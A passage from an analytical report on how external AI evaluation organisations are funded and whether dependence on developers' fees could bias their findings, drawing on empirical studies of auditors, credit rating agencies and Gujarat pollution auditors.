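Credits also leave out everything else a developer buys from a vendor. Nevo told Globes that Irregular improves models' defences and helps train them to be safer. This work matters for the vendor's independence because a developer that dislikes a test report can take all of its business elsewhere.

### What nonprofit tax filings rule out

American nonprofits have to file a public tax return, Form 990, that separates contributions from program service revenue, which is income from selling services connected to their mission. An evaluator's program service revenue should include its fees from developers, along with fees from any other customers. That figure is therefore the most that developers could have paid in fees, even if the filing doesn't name customers.

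METR reported no revenue from selling services in 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists its revenue that year as $13.6 million, with 99.7% from contributions and the rest from investments. This fits METR's policy of refusing developers' money. Its income from the European AI Office either came after 2024 or is in another category of the tax return.

According to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, SecureBio's program service revenue grew from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024. Fees from all customers were still only 4.5% of its $7.3 million in revenue, so it could have lost every developer's fees and kept more than 95% of its income. These figures are from before it tested GPT-5, though, and another increase of that proportion would make fees a much larger share of its revenue.

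The ceiling applies only to fees. A donation from a developer to an evaluator would count as a contribution, and the public copy of the return normally omits donors' names. A reader therefore needs the evaluator's funding policy as well as its tax return. METR's policy rules out such donations, but a reader can't tell from SecureBio's filing data alone whether it received any.

Free model access is even harder to trace, because American nonprofits generally leave donated services out of the revenue they report. METR, for example, spent $8.2 million in 2024. If its free access would have cost another $2 million, developers supplied about a fifth of the resources it used that year, even though its tax return correctly showed no fees from them.

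A single year's records can also give a misleading picture of how much an organization depends on one funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on AI safety funding, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 from money it already had. A donor who gave $20,000 that year would have provided about 91% of its revenue but covered less than three days of its spending. An average over several years shows dependence better when income comes in large grants.

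An evaluator's reserves determine how long it can operate without a funder. METR finished 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

### Who pays when developers don't

Some evaluators publish more than the law requires. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and runs difficult benchmarks, gives dates and amounts for most donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) totaling about $47.8 million since 2022, which is about 96% of the money from all donations with a listed amount. A nonprofit can therefore avoid depending on a developer but still depend heavily on one donor.

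Epoch AI discloses less about its commercial work. It lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what each company paid, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns the questions and can see all the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back. A reader who sees a FrontierMath score in a system card might reasonably take it for a result on an outside organisation's test, without knowing that a developer paid for much of it.

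Funding policies also change. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out such donations, while Transluce accepts them.

Refusing this money can make it harder for an evaluator to hire. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that limited funds made this more difficult when the companies were raising pay. Developers can therefore affect an evaluator's finances even when they give it nothing, because they raise the salaries it has to offer.

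Donors may also have ties to developers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Epoch AI lists a $600,000 donation from Tallinn in January 2025. Tallinn has a history of funding AI safety, but he has also invested in a company whose models Epoch AI may test. A table that sorts income into "philanthropy" and "developers" would not show this connection.

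### A map of evaluations and their funders

The studies above each cover one evaluator. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), links every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

One study mapped 519 evaluations in developers' system cards, about seven per card. Developers did 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166 by others, slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some had received funding from a developer they helped to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field of specialised private evaluators.

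The ICML paper also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied the funding, and that the concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. The comparison with chance matters because a field with few evaluators and few funders would show some concentration even if funders picked evaluators at random.

This is good evidence that evaluators share funders, but weaker evidence about developers' buying power, because the funders include foundations and governments. A few foundations may also dominate the funding simply because few others wanted to pay for this work.

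The 68% figure is more relevant to bargaining power. Developers already do most of the testing they publish, so they have some ability to replace an outside evaluator with their own staff. But the figure is a count of evaluations, so a quick internal test counts as much as a long outside investigation. It doesn't show which tests developers could do well on their own, or how readers would react if the outside evaluations disappeared.

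The mapping depends on what evaluators, funders and developers disclose, as the paper acknowledges. The gaps are probably systematic, because foundations often publish their grants, while contracts between developers and vendors are usually confidential. The visible network may therefore overstate the role of philanthropy and understate that of developers' fees. System cards also include only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, so a vendor that tested a model privately may be missing.

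### What is known about six evaluators

| Evaluator | Known sources of money | Known sums | Approach to developers' money | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; venture investors; a past Open Philanthropy grant | $80 million raised; "millions" in annual revenue; $6.8 million grant | Worked for free at first, now sells to developers | Each client's fees; the full customer list |
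| Haize Labs | OpenAI and Anthropic | No fees disclosed by its chief executive | Sells to developers | Fees; the developers' share of revenue |
| Apollo Research | Venture investors; a past Open Philanthropy grant; evaluation fees | $2.2 million grant | Generally asks for fair market value; refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates | Which developers paid for which evaluations, and how much |
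| METR | Donors; the European AI Office | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | Takes no fees or donations, but uses free model access | The value of the free access; each donor's share |
| SecureBio | Donors; buyers of its services | $326,249 in fees out of $7.3 million in revenue in 2024 | Fees from all buyers were 4.5% of revenue in 2024 | Who paid the fees |
| Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving; some commercial work, including for OpenAI | About $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 | Aims to charge at least consultants' rates | Fees from each developer |

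The evidence is weaker for the companies because their finances are much harder to examine than the nonprofits'. Yet buyer power should matter most for the companies, since they are the most likely to depend on developers' fees.

### Turning a few figures into limits

Even incomplete records can put an upper limit on the share of a vendor's revenue that comes from AI developers. Suppose a vendor has $8 million in annual revenue, and government registers show that $1.2 million of it came from public contracts. AI developers can then account for at most the other $6.8 million, or 85%. Their share may be far lower, because some of that money could come from banks or software companies.

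If a vendor has *n* customers, the largest must account for at least 1/*n* of its revenue, because if every share were smaller than that, the shares would add up to less than 100%. A vendor with five customers therefore gets at least 20% of its revenue from the largest. This works only if the count is complete. If the vendor has another five customers that nobody has named, the minimum falls to 10%.

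Suppose the hypothetical vendor has exactly five customers: one government agency, which pays the $1.2 million, and four developers. The largest developer must pay at least a quarter of the remaining $6.8 million, which is $1.7 million or about 21% of the vendor's revenue. It could pay nearly all of the $6.8 million, or almost 85% of revenue. The sum of squared revenue shares could therefore range from 0.20 to almost 0.75. If the four developers paid equal amounts, the vendor could lose any one client and keep more than three-quarters of its revenue, but if one developer paid nearly all of the $6.8 million, the vendor would probably have to close after losing it.

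This range would narrow a lot if the vendor announced that a developer was paying it $3 million a year, because the largest customer's share would then have to be at least 37.5%. A statement about contract size, such as the one from Irregular's founders, is therefore more informative than another customer logo, especially if it also gives the contract's length.

The contract values in government registers often cover several years or give the maximum the government might spend, so they can overstate a vendor's government revenue for a single year. If the $1.2 million in the example was for three years of work, only $400,000 belongs to one year, and the developers' maximum possible share of the vendor's revenue rises from 85% to 95%. Missing contracts are less of a problem. A secret defence contract, for example, would make the developers' true share lower than the calculation suggests, but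 85% would still be a correct upper limit.

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish accounts. British companies do, but small ones have been able to leave out the profit and loss account, which contains revenue, and publish only a balance sheet. A balance sheet can still be used to work out profit. If a company's retained profits rise from £400,000 to £900,000 in a year and it paid no dividends, it made £500,000 that year. But the balance sheet doesn't show how many customers that money came from. If a vendor operates in more than one country, for example with a British office and an American parent company, its British accounts may also cover only part of the business.

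The reporting model uses each client's share of the vendor's quasi-rents (fees minus avoidable costs), which even a complete list of payments would not measure exactly. Suppose one developer pays the hypothetical vendor $4 million for custom work, and the vendor would save $3.5 million in staff and computing costs without it, leaving a quasi-rent of $500,000. The other clients also pay $4 million in total, but the avoidable costs of serving them are only $2 million, so their quasi-rents are $2 million. The developer accounts for half of the vendor's revenue but only 20% of its quasi-rents, below the 25% limit in the earlier example.

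That assumes the vendor can cut its costs quickly. If it has to keep paying the specialists it hired for the developer, and losing the contract would save it only $1 million, the quasi-rent rises to $3 million and the developer's share to 60%. A vendor with a permanent team for one developer may therefore depend more on that developer than a vendor that uses freelancers does, even when both earn the same fees.

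## What studies of auditors and rating agencies found about important clients

AI evaluation vendors don't publish what each customer pays them, but companies in many countries have to disclose what they pay their auditors. Accounting researchers can therefore test whether auditors go easier on the clients they depend on. Most of the large American and Australian studies have found no sign that they do. Research on credit rating agencies, which also take fees from the companies they assess, suggests that the agencies do go easier on important clients.

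### How researchers measure importance and quality

Client importance is one client's share of an auditor's income, and it depends on whose income the researcher counts. An audit fee of $1 million a year might be 40% of the fees that the partner in charge brings in, 5% of the partner's office's fees and 0.01% of the whole firm's. Losing that client would barely reduce the firm's income, but the partner might lose a promotion.

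Audit quality is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely see what the auditor found. As a measure, many researchers use the going-concern opinion, a warning in the audit report of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. Companies dislike these warnings, so an auditor that depends on a client has a reason to withhold one. Researchers usually limit the test to companies in financial trouble, since the question rarely comes up for healthy ones.

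A second measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that is not cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet, and managers can use them to shift profit between years. If a company reports a profit of $12 million but its operations generated $5 million in cash, its accruals are $7 million. Researchers predict a normal amount from the company's industry, sales growth and equipment. If the prediction is $4 million, the other $3 million is abnormal. Large abnormal accruals in either direction suggest that the auditor gave the managers a lot of freedom, although the predictions are rough.

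Some researchers count restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. A restatement is much more direct evidence of a bad audit, but it is rare, and an error that nobody catches never leads to one.

### Large clients in America and Australia

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American companies that used one of the largest audit firms in 1996. They read the letterhead on each audit report to find out which of 499 local offices had issued it. Companies did not yet have to disclose audit fees, so the researchers estimated each client's importance from its share of the total sales of all the listed companies that the office audited.

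Of the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a going-concern opinion. More important clients were slightly more likely to get one. If a company's share of an office's business rose by ten percentage points, its estimated chance would rise from about 9% to about 10%, but this result just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The evidence on accruals was stronger. In a sample of 4,952 companies, more important clients had smaller abnormal accruals, which suggests that auditors gave them less freedom.

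However, Reynolds and Francis used the logarithm of sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. By their measure, a company with $10 billion in sales is less than twice as important as one with $10 million in the same office. A client's score therefore depends mostly on how many clients the office has. This makes the study weaker evidence about an office that gets half its income from one very large client, the situation most like an AI vendor's.

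Later researchers could use actual fees. Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, measured a client's importance by dividing its fees by the audit firm's American revenue, or by the estimated revenue of the firm's local office. Among 1,871 clients of the five largest firms, they found no statistically significant link between importance and abnormal accruals. Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, tested whether auditors in Australia, where companies already had to disclose fees, were less willing to qualify an opinion (state a reservation about the accounts) when they depended on the client's fees. They found that dependence made no difference, whether they measured it for the national firm or the local office.

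*Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Li, 2009) compared American audits before and after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened the regulation of auditors. Li measured how much of an office's fees from listed companies came from each distressed client. This share had no relation to going-concern opinions in 2001, but in 2003 clients with a larger share were more likely to receive one. Yang and Guan also found stricter treatment in 2002 and 2003, when important clients of the largest audit firms had smaller abnormal accruals.

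The strictness did not last. In *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, Kao, Li and Zhang extended the data to 2011 and found little relation between fee dependence and going-concern opinions after 2003. They concluded that the strictness was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. AI evaluators may also be unusually strict in the months after a well-known failure, and their reports from those months would then be a poor guide to their usual behavior.

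The newest studies look at individual partners. *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?* (Krishnan and Hossain, 2017) used Australian data from 2003 to 2015, with at least 11,565 annual observations in each test. When a company provided a larger share of its audit partner's fees, the partner was more likely to issue a going-concern opinion and the company had smaller abnormal accruals. The company's importance to the office made no further difference once the researchers controlled for its importance to the partner. *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) reached similar conclusions about partners, but the two papers share an author.

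Krishnan and Hossain found one exception. In a small part of their sample, partners' important clients were more likely to meet or narrowly beat a profit target, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the accounts to reach it.

### Where important clients got milder treatment

*Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) examines modified opinions, which include going-concern warnings and other departures from a clean report. From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to give a modified opinion to an important client. From 2001 to 2004, after reforms had made the legal environment friendlier to investors, they were more likely to do so. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that auditors respond differently to the same dependence on a client when the rules around them change.

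Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, used a different measure: audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. By this measure, Chinese partners did worse audits for their important clients. The public doesn't normally see these corrections, so auditors may give way mainly in decisions that outsiders can't check. If so, studies of published opinions would miss it.

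Krishnan and Hossain also review research from Taiwan and Britain. In Taiwan, Chi and colleagues found that partners at smaller audit firms compromised their independence for important clients, but partners at the largest firms did not. In Britain, Ferguson and colleagues found that clients that were important to an audit office had larger abnormal accruals and more restatements.

If fear of lawsuits keeps auditors honest, depending on a client's fees should compromise their work most where lawsuits are rare. *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting* (Hope and Langli, 2007) looked for this effect among private companies in Norway, where auditors faced only 40 court cases between 1945 and 2005, 12 of them over annual accounts or audit reports. A bad audit of a private company also does less harm to an auditor's reputation than a bad audit of a public one. The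 study excluded the companies closest to bankruptcy because liquidators investigate the auditor's work after a company collapses.

There was still no sign of leniency in 42,296 annual observations of moderately distressed companies. Auditors who earned high fees were no less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, whether the measure was the whole fee or only the part that the company's size, complexity and risk could not explain. Auditors were also no less likely to issue one to the clients that provided the largest shares of their income.

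Professional ethics may have kept the auditors honest, as Hope and Langli suggest, but Norwegian auditors also risked losing their licences. Each year, the country's financial regulator made about 113 on-site inspections and withdrew about seven licences. The fees were also small. The average client paid the equivalent of about $6,000 a year, and the highest-paying tenth averaged about $24,000, although the researchers thought the larger amount would matter to most Norwegian audit firms.

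### Why the findings conflict

Differences in courts, regulators and reputation explain part of the disagreement among the studies. The reversal in China fits this explanation, and so does the difference between large and small firms in Taiwan, because a well-known firm has more reputation to lose. The findings from Norway fit only if the threat of losing a licence can take the place of the threat of a lawsuit.

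Reynolds and Francis's result disappeared when they measured each client's importance to the whole firm instead of the office, because no client is important to a firm of that size. A firm-level study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that dependence is harmless. DeAngelo's argument that auditors with many clients are more independent may also apply to offices. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports that larger offices issued more going-concern opinions and that their clients had smaller abnormal accruals, even after allowing for each client's relative size. Larger offices may also have more experienced staff, which could explain these results.

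Important clients differ from other clients in ways that can hide leniency. Suppose an auditor normally charges a company $1 million, but the company gets into trouble, the audit takes longer and the fee rises to $1.4 million. The client is now more important and also more likely to deserve a going-concern opinion. A researcher who doesn't fully account for the trouble could conclude that auditors are strict with important clients. This may have happened in some of Hope and Langli's tests, where higher fees went with more going-concern opinions until the researchers added more information about the auditors and the companies. Krishnan and Hossain compared each company with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between companies but not the effects of temporary trouble.

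Most of these studies also compare auditors' important clients with their less important ones. Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors were objective about the smaller clients. If an auditor were equally lenient with everyone, the comparison would show no difference. Hope and Langli considered such uniform leniency unlikely, partly because Norwegian auditors had warned about 62% of the companies that later went bankrupt, compared with 40% to 50% in American studies. The comparison would be harder to make in AI evaluation, because a vendor that works only for a few frontier developers may have no unimportant clients.

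### What happened at the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the 1970s, but now the issuer, the bank or company selling the debt, pays. The best evidence on important clients comes from structured debt, in which a bank pools many mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches, some safer than others. A few large issuers dealt repeatedly with the same three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In 2007 and 2008, agencies downgraded thousands of these securities, some by as many as ten grades.

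*Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, by He, Qian and Strahan, found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, mortgage securities from large issuers offered higher yields than similar securities from small issuers, even when they were rated AAA, the top grade. Their prices also fell more later. Investors seem to have suspected, correctly, that large issuers' AAA ratings were less reliable. This doesn't show that the agencies were favouring large issuers, because those issuers' loans may have been riskier in ways the agencies honestly missed.

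*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) better separates the effect of the issuer from the effect of its business relationship with the rating agency. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America had S&P rate $157 billion of its securities and Fitch $89 billion, while Royal Bank of Scotland had each agency rate $164 billion. If agencies give higher ratings to issuers that bring them more business, Bank of America's deals should get higher ratings from S&P than from Fitch. This comparison holds the bank's reputation and skill constant.

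The two researchers studied 672 mostly European deals, which gave them 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. For each pair, they converted the ratings into the extra interest that investors normally demanded for securities with those ratings. They adjusted for guarantees, late payments on the loans and other signs of risk. When an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business, the agency's ratings implied about 41% less extra interest. For a typical deal, the difference is 0.04 percentage points, or $400,000 a year on $1 billion of debt if investors took the ratings at face value.

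Rating agencies favoured important clients more on complicated deals with many tranches, whose ratings are harder for outsiders to check. The favouritism was also stronger during the boom, when few borrowers defaulted and an inflated rating was unlikely to be exposed soon.

An issuer may also have sent more business to an agency because its ratings were already more generous. Efing and Hau counted business from the six months before and the six months after each deal, so their estimate could include this effect. Investors get inflated ratings either way, but a limit on one client's share of fees would do little to stop issuers from choosing the most generous agency, though it might help an agency that is afraid of losing a customer.

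The agencies' contracts and internal procedures increased the pressure. An agency typically received its full fee only if it issued the rating, so an issuer could turn down a bad rating without paying the full fee. According to the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P, a 2004 memorandum also gave the staff who managed client relationships a role in discussions of the rating criteria. S&P settled the case for $1.375 billion in 2015.

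### When an auditor has to act on fee dependence

Regulators worry about past failures, so they restrict fee dependence even though much of the audit research is reassuring. In 1978, an American commission on auditors pointed out that Equity Funding, an insurance group at the centre of a famous fraud, had provided more than 40% of its auditor's fees. Australia's accounting profession later suggested that one client should provide no more than about 15% of an office's fees.

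The international ethics code for accountants and the European Union's 2014 Audit Regulation both set a 15% threshold for the share of an audit firm's total fees that comes from one client, if that client is a public interest entity. These entities include listed companies, banks and insurers. The code's current fee rules took effect in December 2022.

| Rule | When it applies | First step | If dependence continues |
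|---|---|---|---|
| International code, public interest entities | More than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row | The firm considers an outside accountant's review before it issues its second-year opinion | The firm must resign after the fifth year, with a narrow public-interest exception |
| International code, other clients | More than 30% for five years in a row | The firm considers an outside review of the fifth year's audit | The firm considers a review again each year |
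| EU law, public interest entities | More than 15% for three years in a row | The firm tells the client's audit committee, which considers a review by another auditor | The committee decides whether the firm can stay, for at most two more years |

A vendor would need at least seven equal-sized customers to keep each at 15% of revenue or less. The hypothetical vendor with $8 million in revenue and four developers as clients would exceed the limit however the developers divided their payments, since the largest must provide at least 21%. If AI vendors had to resign after five years, many would lose most of their business, and the developers would have few qualified evaluators to replace them. An outside review before publication seems more practical, but the reviewer would probably be another evaluator that wants work from the same developers.

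### How far the findings carry over to AI evaluation

American auditors have much more to fear from lawsuits than AI evaluators do. Reynolds and Francis calculated that if General Motors' market value fell by 10%, a claim for the loss would exceed the annual global revenue of any of the five largest audit firms. An investor who relied on false accounts can show how much money they lost. It is less clear who could sue an evaluator that missed a dangerous capability, or how a court would calculate the damage. The American finding that auditors are stricter with large clients is therefore weak evidence that AI evaluation vendors would be too.

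The Norwegian study shows that auditors can resist client pressure even where lawsuits are rare, but whether this applies to AI evaluators depends on why the auditors resisted. If they resisted because a regulator could withdraw their licences, the result offers no reassurance about AI vendors, whose evaluators have no professional licence to lose. If they resisted for ethical reasons, the result may carry over, since many evaluators chose the work because they worry about AI risks.

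Auditing standards also help auditors resist pressure from clients. If a client objects to a warning, the partner can reply that the standard requires one when there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for the next twelve months. An AI evaluator that calls a model's rate of deception "low" has no comparable standard to cite, so the developer can argue about the wording. Rating agencies were in a similar position because they set their own criteria.

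The higher yields on large issuers' securities show that investors can notice a problem with ratings before the errors come to light. Nobody trades on AI evaluation results in this way, so researchers can't use prices to learn whether readers trust one vendor's reports less than another's.

AI vendors appear to differ most from auditors in how many clients they have. The average office in Reynolds and Francis's study had 13.5 listed clients and belonged to a national firm with many more. Structured debt has few issuers and repeated deals, so it is a closer match for a market with a handful of frontier developers.

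Mistakes are also easier to see in finance than in AI evaluation, because outsiders can see whether a company survives the year or a borrower repays, although it took a financial crisis to expose many of the bad ratings. Once an AI model is on sale, outsiders can find some of the dangers an evaluator missed, but not those in internal systems or unreleased checkpoints. The Chinese research on audit adjustments and the larger favours for complicated debt both suggest that leniency is most likely where outsiders can't easily check the work.

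On most of these points, AI vendors resemble rating agencies more than auditors. One difference in the vendors' favour is that OpenAI's stated policy is not to pay by results, whereas a rating agency could lose most of its fee if the issuer disliked the rating.

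## What experiments show when the assessed party chooses and pays

Most studies of audit fees would miss an auditor that was equally lenient with every client. An experiment can detect such leniency by changing who hires the auditor and comparing the reports with the truth, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Some rules are meant to keep auditors independent. For example, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw a firm's certificate for false reporting.

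These rules did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

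- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

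The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could check the auditors' honesty in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler fumes, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell. A reading just below the limit makes a plant look compliant without attracting the regulator's attention.

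Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The new arrangement reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at plants under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

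About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the effect comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time for readings over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. More honest AI evaluations would likewise change developers' behaviour only if a bad result had consequences, whether imposed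 by a regulator, by customers or by the developer's own safety policy.

### Which part of the new arrangement worked

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if a central fund paid the fees. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe the auditor it was given, and an auditor who received a higher fee could just keep the extra money.

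Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay, one part of the new arrangement, helped. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

The repeat measurements alone may also have improved accuracy. Audit firms became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them when one of their readings had recently been checked. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that spot checks can improve AI evaluation reports even if developers keep hiring their own evaluators. To spot-check a report on an unreleased model, though, a second evaluator would also need access from the developer.

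### Choosing the auditor and paying the fee

In a laboratory experiment, Pensamiento and Valdés separated the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. Their paper, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, concerns audits of how responsibly suppliers behave. Some participants played firms and others played auditors. The auditor saw imperfect evidence about a firm's practices and had to report them as either good or bad. A good report earned the firm money, and a wrong report hurt a nonprofit organisation.

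In one version, the firm chose the auditor and paid the fee. In another, the firm paid an auditor whom it had not chosen, and in a third it did neither. The auditor's fee was the same in all three. Being chosen was valuable because the auditor whom a firm picked had lower costs than the one left over. The researchers ran the experiment twice, and halved this advantage the second time. Their online appendix gives the share of good reports:

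| Firm's role | First study | Second study | Second study, when the evidence pointed to bad practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% | 42% |
| Only paid the auditor | 60% | 64% | 20% |
| Neither | 64% | 62% | 21% |

The evidence was equally favourable on average in every version, so the extra good reports in the first row reflect leniency. Payment by the assessed party made no significant difference on its own. In the second study, the overall differences were not statistically significant, but auditors chosen by the firm were clearly more lenient when the evidence against it was strong.

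The firms also shopped for favorable audit opinions when they could choose their auditor. In 65% of cases, they picked auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time. They picked stricter auditors in only 34% to 42% of cases.

The results suggest that a developer could keep paying for evaluations without much harm if somebody else chose the evaluator. But the firms in the experiment could not negotiate the fee or withhold it, while a developer can offer a vendor a larger contract or delay a payment. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the firm chooses the auditor and somebody else pays, so we can't tell whether choice is enough to cause leniency or whether the firm must also pay.

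Another option is to let the people who rely on the report choose the auditor. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) tested this in experimental markets by varying whether managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Mayhew and Pike could measure violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in a real audit. Their results suggest that auditors violated their independence less often when investors controlled hiring and firing.

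Outside the laboratory, formally changing who hires the assessor may not end the assessed party's influence over the choice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required American companies' audit committees, rather than their managers, to hire the auditor. *Auditor Hiring Control*, a working paper on the change, reports that managers are still involved. A developer could similarly keep some influence over an independent body's choice of AI evaluator, for example by recommending evaluators or refusing some of them access on security grounds.

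### Deliberate concessions and unconscious bias

An assessor can knowingly report something more favourable than it believes, or it can sincerely reach a biased conclusion. The Gujarat auditors seem to have misreported knowingly. The same firms reported more accurately when the incentives changed, and so many readings just under a legal limit are unlikely to be accidental.

The auditors in the supplier experiment also seem to have been knowingly lenient. Those the firm had chosen were no more likely to believe that its practices were good, but they were more willing to say so. Pensamiento and Valdés attribute this mainly to gratitude. Auditors who had been passed over had just as much reason to give a good report in the hope of future work, but in the first study the extra leniency appeared mainly among auditors who had been picked or who said they felt obliged to the firm, and a fixed fee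 would not remove that sense of obligation.

Other experiments found bias that people did not fully recognise. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave five difficult cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. In one case, a company had paid $200 million for a loss-making football team with more debts than assets and recorded the purchase as a $212 million asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for a possible investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

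The difference is modest, but no participant's income depended on the answers, and the consent form had warned participants that the study was about auditor independence and bias. Because the accounting rules gave no clear answer in these cases, the experiment can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's auditors too strict.

The researchers' second experiment had a better benchmark, an expert panel's estimate that a fictional company was worth $14 million. Participants advised either the company's buyer or its seller. After giving their public advice, they privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to the experts' figure. The sellers' advisers privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million,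 but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on the deal, and some the chance of future business from their client. The pay scheme had no significant effect on their private estimates, but the experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among three pay schemes and two sides, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee and some never met their client, but the two sides' private estimates still differed by about $5 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client did not significantly increase the bias, but this is weak evidence about evaluators who work inside a developer for months.

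These advisers had first argued for one side and then tried to be impartial. An AI evaluator that only tests models has a more neutral job, so the advisers more closely resemble a vendor that also helps the developer improve its safeguards, as Irregular does. Such a vendor may want the improved model to pass for reasons unrelated to the next contract.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory, called "moral seduction", of why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, an evaluator's sincere belief in its own independence is weak evidence that its reports are unbiased.

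The distinction also affects which remedies are likely to work. Heavier penalties and a greater chance of exposure discourage deliberate concessions, but they do much less about a bias the evaluator doesn't notice. To reduce that bias, an evaluator could set its criteria before seeing the results, or ask a colleague who doesn't know which developer made the model to interpret them. Both would help most with judgments such as whether a model's rate of deception is "low".

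Unconscious bias would also be harder to detect. If an evaluator sincerely reaches too mild a conclusion, its private findings will be as mild as its public report, so comparing the two will not reveal the bias, and someone would have to repeat the test.

### Would more clients have made the auditors honest?

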